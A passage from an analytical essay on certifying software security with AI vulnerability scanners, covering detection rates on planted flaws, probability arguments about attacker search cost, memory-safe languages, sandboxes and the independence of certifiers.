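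The results on planted flaws help readers judge how much the detector could have missed when it reported a clean result. It found 46 of the 50 planted memory errors, so its true success rate on flaws like these is probably between 81% and 98%. For access mistakes, the rate could be between 32% and 77%. Both ranges are too high if the planted flaws were easier to find than real ones. A hospital that cares most about who can see its records would learn from the access result that the detector may miss half of the relevant mistakes.

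The 3% comes from the rule of three, since 100 runs without a find give 3/100. It leaves out any flaw that this detector can never find. The detector found 11 of the 20 planted access mistakes, and running the same search again might well miss the other nine. A certificate that printed the 3% without this result would be accurate but very misleading.

The proof covers only the image decoder, but if its assumptions hold, it rules out all memory errors there. No other entry in the certificate does this. The certificate states the assumptions in the same entry as the guarantee so that people don't quote the guarantee without them.

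Choosing the expiry date takes judgement. Three months is short for a hospital, which may take weeks to install an update, but long given how often new models appear. The manufacturer's responsibility doesn't end with the certificate. Freshfields explains that under EU liability rules for products sold from 9 December 2026, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect that exists because it failed to supply a security update it could have supplied.

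### What a search of a stated cost can show

The simplest truthful claim in the sample is that a $20,000 search found no flaw. Safes have had comparable ratings for decades. A safe rated TL-30 has withstood 30 minutes of attack by experts using a specified set of tools, and buyers understand that a burglar with more time may get in.

For software, one can work out how much protection such a claim gives against an attacker who uses the same model. Let q be the chance that one complete search of a program finds nothing. If an attacker independently repeats the whole search, the chance that the certifier finds nothing and the attacker finds something is

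q × (1 − q).

This can't exceed 25%, however many flaws the program has. It reaches 25% when q is one-half.

Now suppose the attacker can do only a tenth as many runs as the certifier, and let m be the chance that the attacker's search finds nothing. The certifier's search is ten times as long, so it finds nothing with probability m¹⁰. The chance that the program passes and the attacker then succeeds is m¹⁰ × (1 − m), which is highest when m = 10/11, at about 3.5%. If a certifier scans 1,000 programs, then on average the attacker will break into at most 35 of the programs that pass. The share of certified programs broken into can be higher than 3.5%, because fewer than 1,000 may pass. If only 100 pass, the attacker could break into as many as 21 of them on average.

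However, if 500 attackers each independently do a tenth as much searching as the certifier, their combined search is 50 times as large. The chance that a program passes and that at least one of them then finds a flaw in it can be as high as 91%. A claim about cost is therefore more useful for a program that few people want to attack than for a popular browser.

The calculation also fails against an attacker with a better model. Suppose the certifier's model can never find a certain flaw, but a newer model finds it in 30% of runs. An attacker who spends $400 on two runs of the newer model then has a 51% chance of finding it. The statement about the $20,000 search would still be true but useless as a guide to risk. This probably happened with radare2, where a different scanner reported 372 flaws after an earlier AI scan and years of testing.

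A certificate should state the model and the number of runs as well as the dollar cost, because prices also change. If the cost of running the named model falls by 90%, an attacker can repeat the $20,000 search for $2,000.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on finding every flaw

Developers can also remove a whole class of flaws without finding any of them. Ordinary code in a memory-safe language such as Rust can't write outside its own memory unless the compiler or a section marked "unsafe" has a bug. Google reports that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, as its programmers wrote more new code in such languages.

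Suppose a program has 100 unknown flaws, 70 of which are memory errors. A detector with 70% recall finds 70 flaws, and engineers must then fix each one correctly. Rewriting the program in a memory-safe language would remove nearly all the memory errors at once, and the same detector could then find 21 of the other 30 flaws. The rewrite might add other kinds of mistakes and would be a huge job for a program like Firefox, but a certifier can check fairly easily which language each file is in.

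Mozilla achieved a similar effect with a smaller change to its JavaScript objects. An object that lacks a property can inherit it from a shared object called a prototype. If privileged code checks whether a request has the property "allowed", an attacker who adds "allowed" to the prototype makes every request without its own value appear to have permission. Instead of repairing each such mistake separately, Mozilla froze the prototypes so that nobody could add anything to them. The freeze also blocks attacks that rely on undiscovered mistakes, provided that they need to tamper with a frozen prototype. The AI model's many failed attempts are therefore better evidence than an ordinary clean scan, because they show a known defence stopping an active attacker, and engineers can explain why it works.

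A sandbox limits what an attacker can do with a program's flaws, although it doesn't remove them. A records program could run its report generator in a separate process that can't open the patient database. An attacker who takes over the report generator would then need another flaw to reach the records.

AI models can test this kind of barrier directly. When Mozilla uses its harness to look for ways to escape the sandbox, it lets the model rewrite the code inside, as if an attacker had already taken over that part of the browser. A certifier could do the same and report how many runs failed to escape. This evidence doesn't depend on how many flaws the report generator has, because the test assumes an attacker already controls it.

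But sandboxes have flaws too. One of the bugs the AI found was in RLBox, which Firefox uses to confine third-party libraries. The code that checked values leaving the sandbox had a gap that an attacker could use to escape. Such checks are usually much smaller than the code they confine, which makes them better candidates for formal proof.

Defenders can also run software that detects and blocks attacks. Mayoral-Vilches describes tests in which an AI agent attacked a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower. Against the humanoid, the attacker achieved 79% of its objectives when there was no defence, but only 14% once a defensive system with its own AI agent was running. For the mower, the share fell from 75% to 8%. These are a vendor's own results, and an attacker who knew about the defence might do better. The attacker still achieved some objectives, so the results support a claim that the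 defence reduces harm, but not a claim that the system has no flaws.

### Who should sign?

A company that sells a detector has a financial interest in certificates based on it. The company wants customers to return, and customers want a clean result. Neither will notice a missed flaw when the certificate is signed, so a detector that finds fewer flaws could sell better.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objects that Anthropic reported large numbers of vulnerabilities but withheld the details and asked people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers. But while outsiders can check a reported flaw once a repair is out, they can't check a claim that a secret search missed nothing.

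The Common Criteria partly separate these roles. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product and a national body issues the certificate, although the manufacturer usually pays the laboratory. The Cyber Resilience Act lets manufacturers assess most products themselves, with stricter procedures for more important ones. An independent assessor would have to examine the manufacturer's evidence, as with the safety case for a driverless car.

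For AI analysis, the most important step is to have someone other than the seller control the test. Someone outside both companies should plant the flaws and keep them secret, because a vendor who knows them can tune the detector to find them. The certifier should keep complete logs of the search and use models from at least two developers, so that it doesn't depend on one company's product. Getting access to those models may be difficult, since developers decide who can use their strongest ones. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, and a certifier that needed the company's permission to use it would be less independent than it appeared.

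Certifiers should also publish any flaw later found within the scope of a valid certificate, along with the age of the certificate and the reason the search missed the flaw. Buyers could then compare certifiers by their failures. A certifier that had to pay for part of the damage would have another reason to search properly, and to refuse a certificate when its detector kept missing planted flaws.
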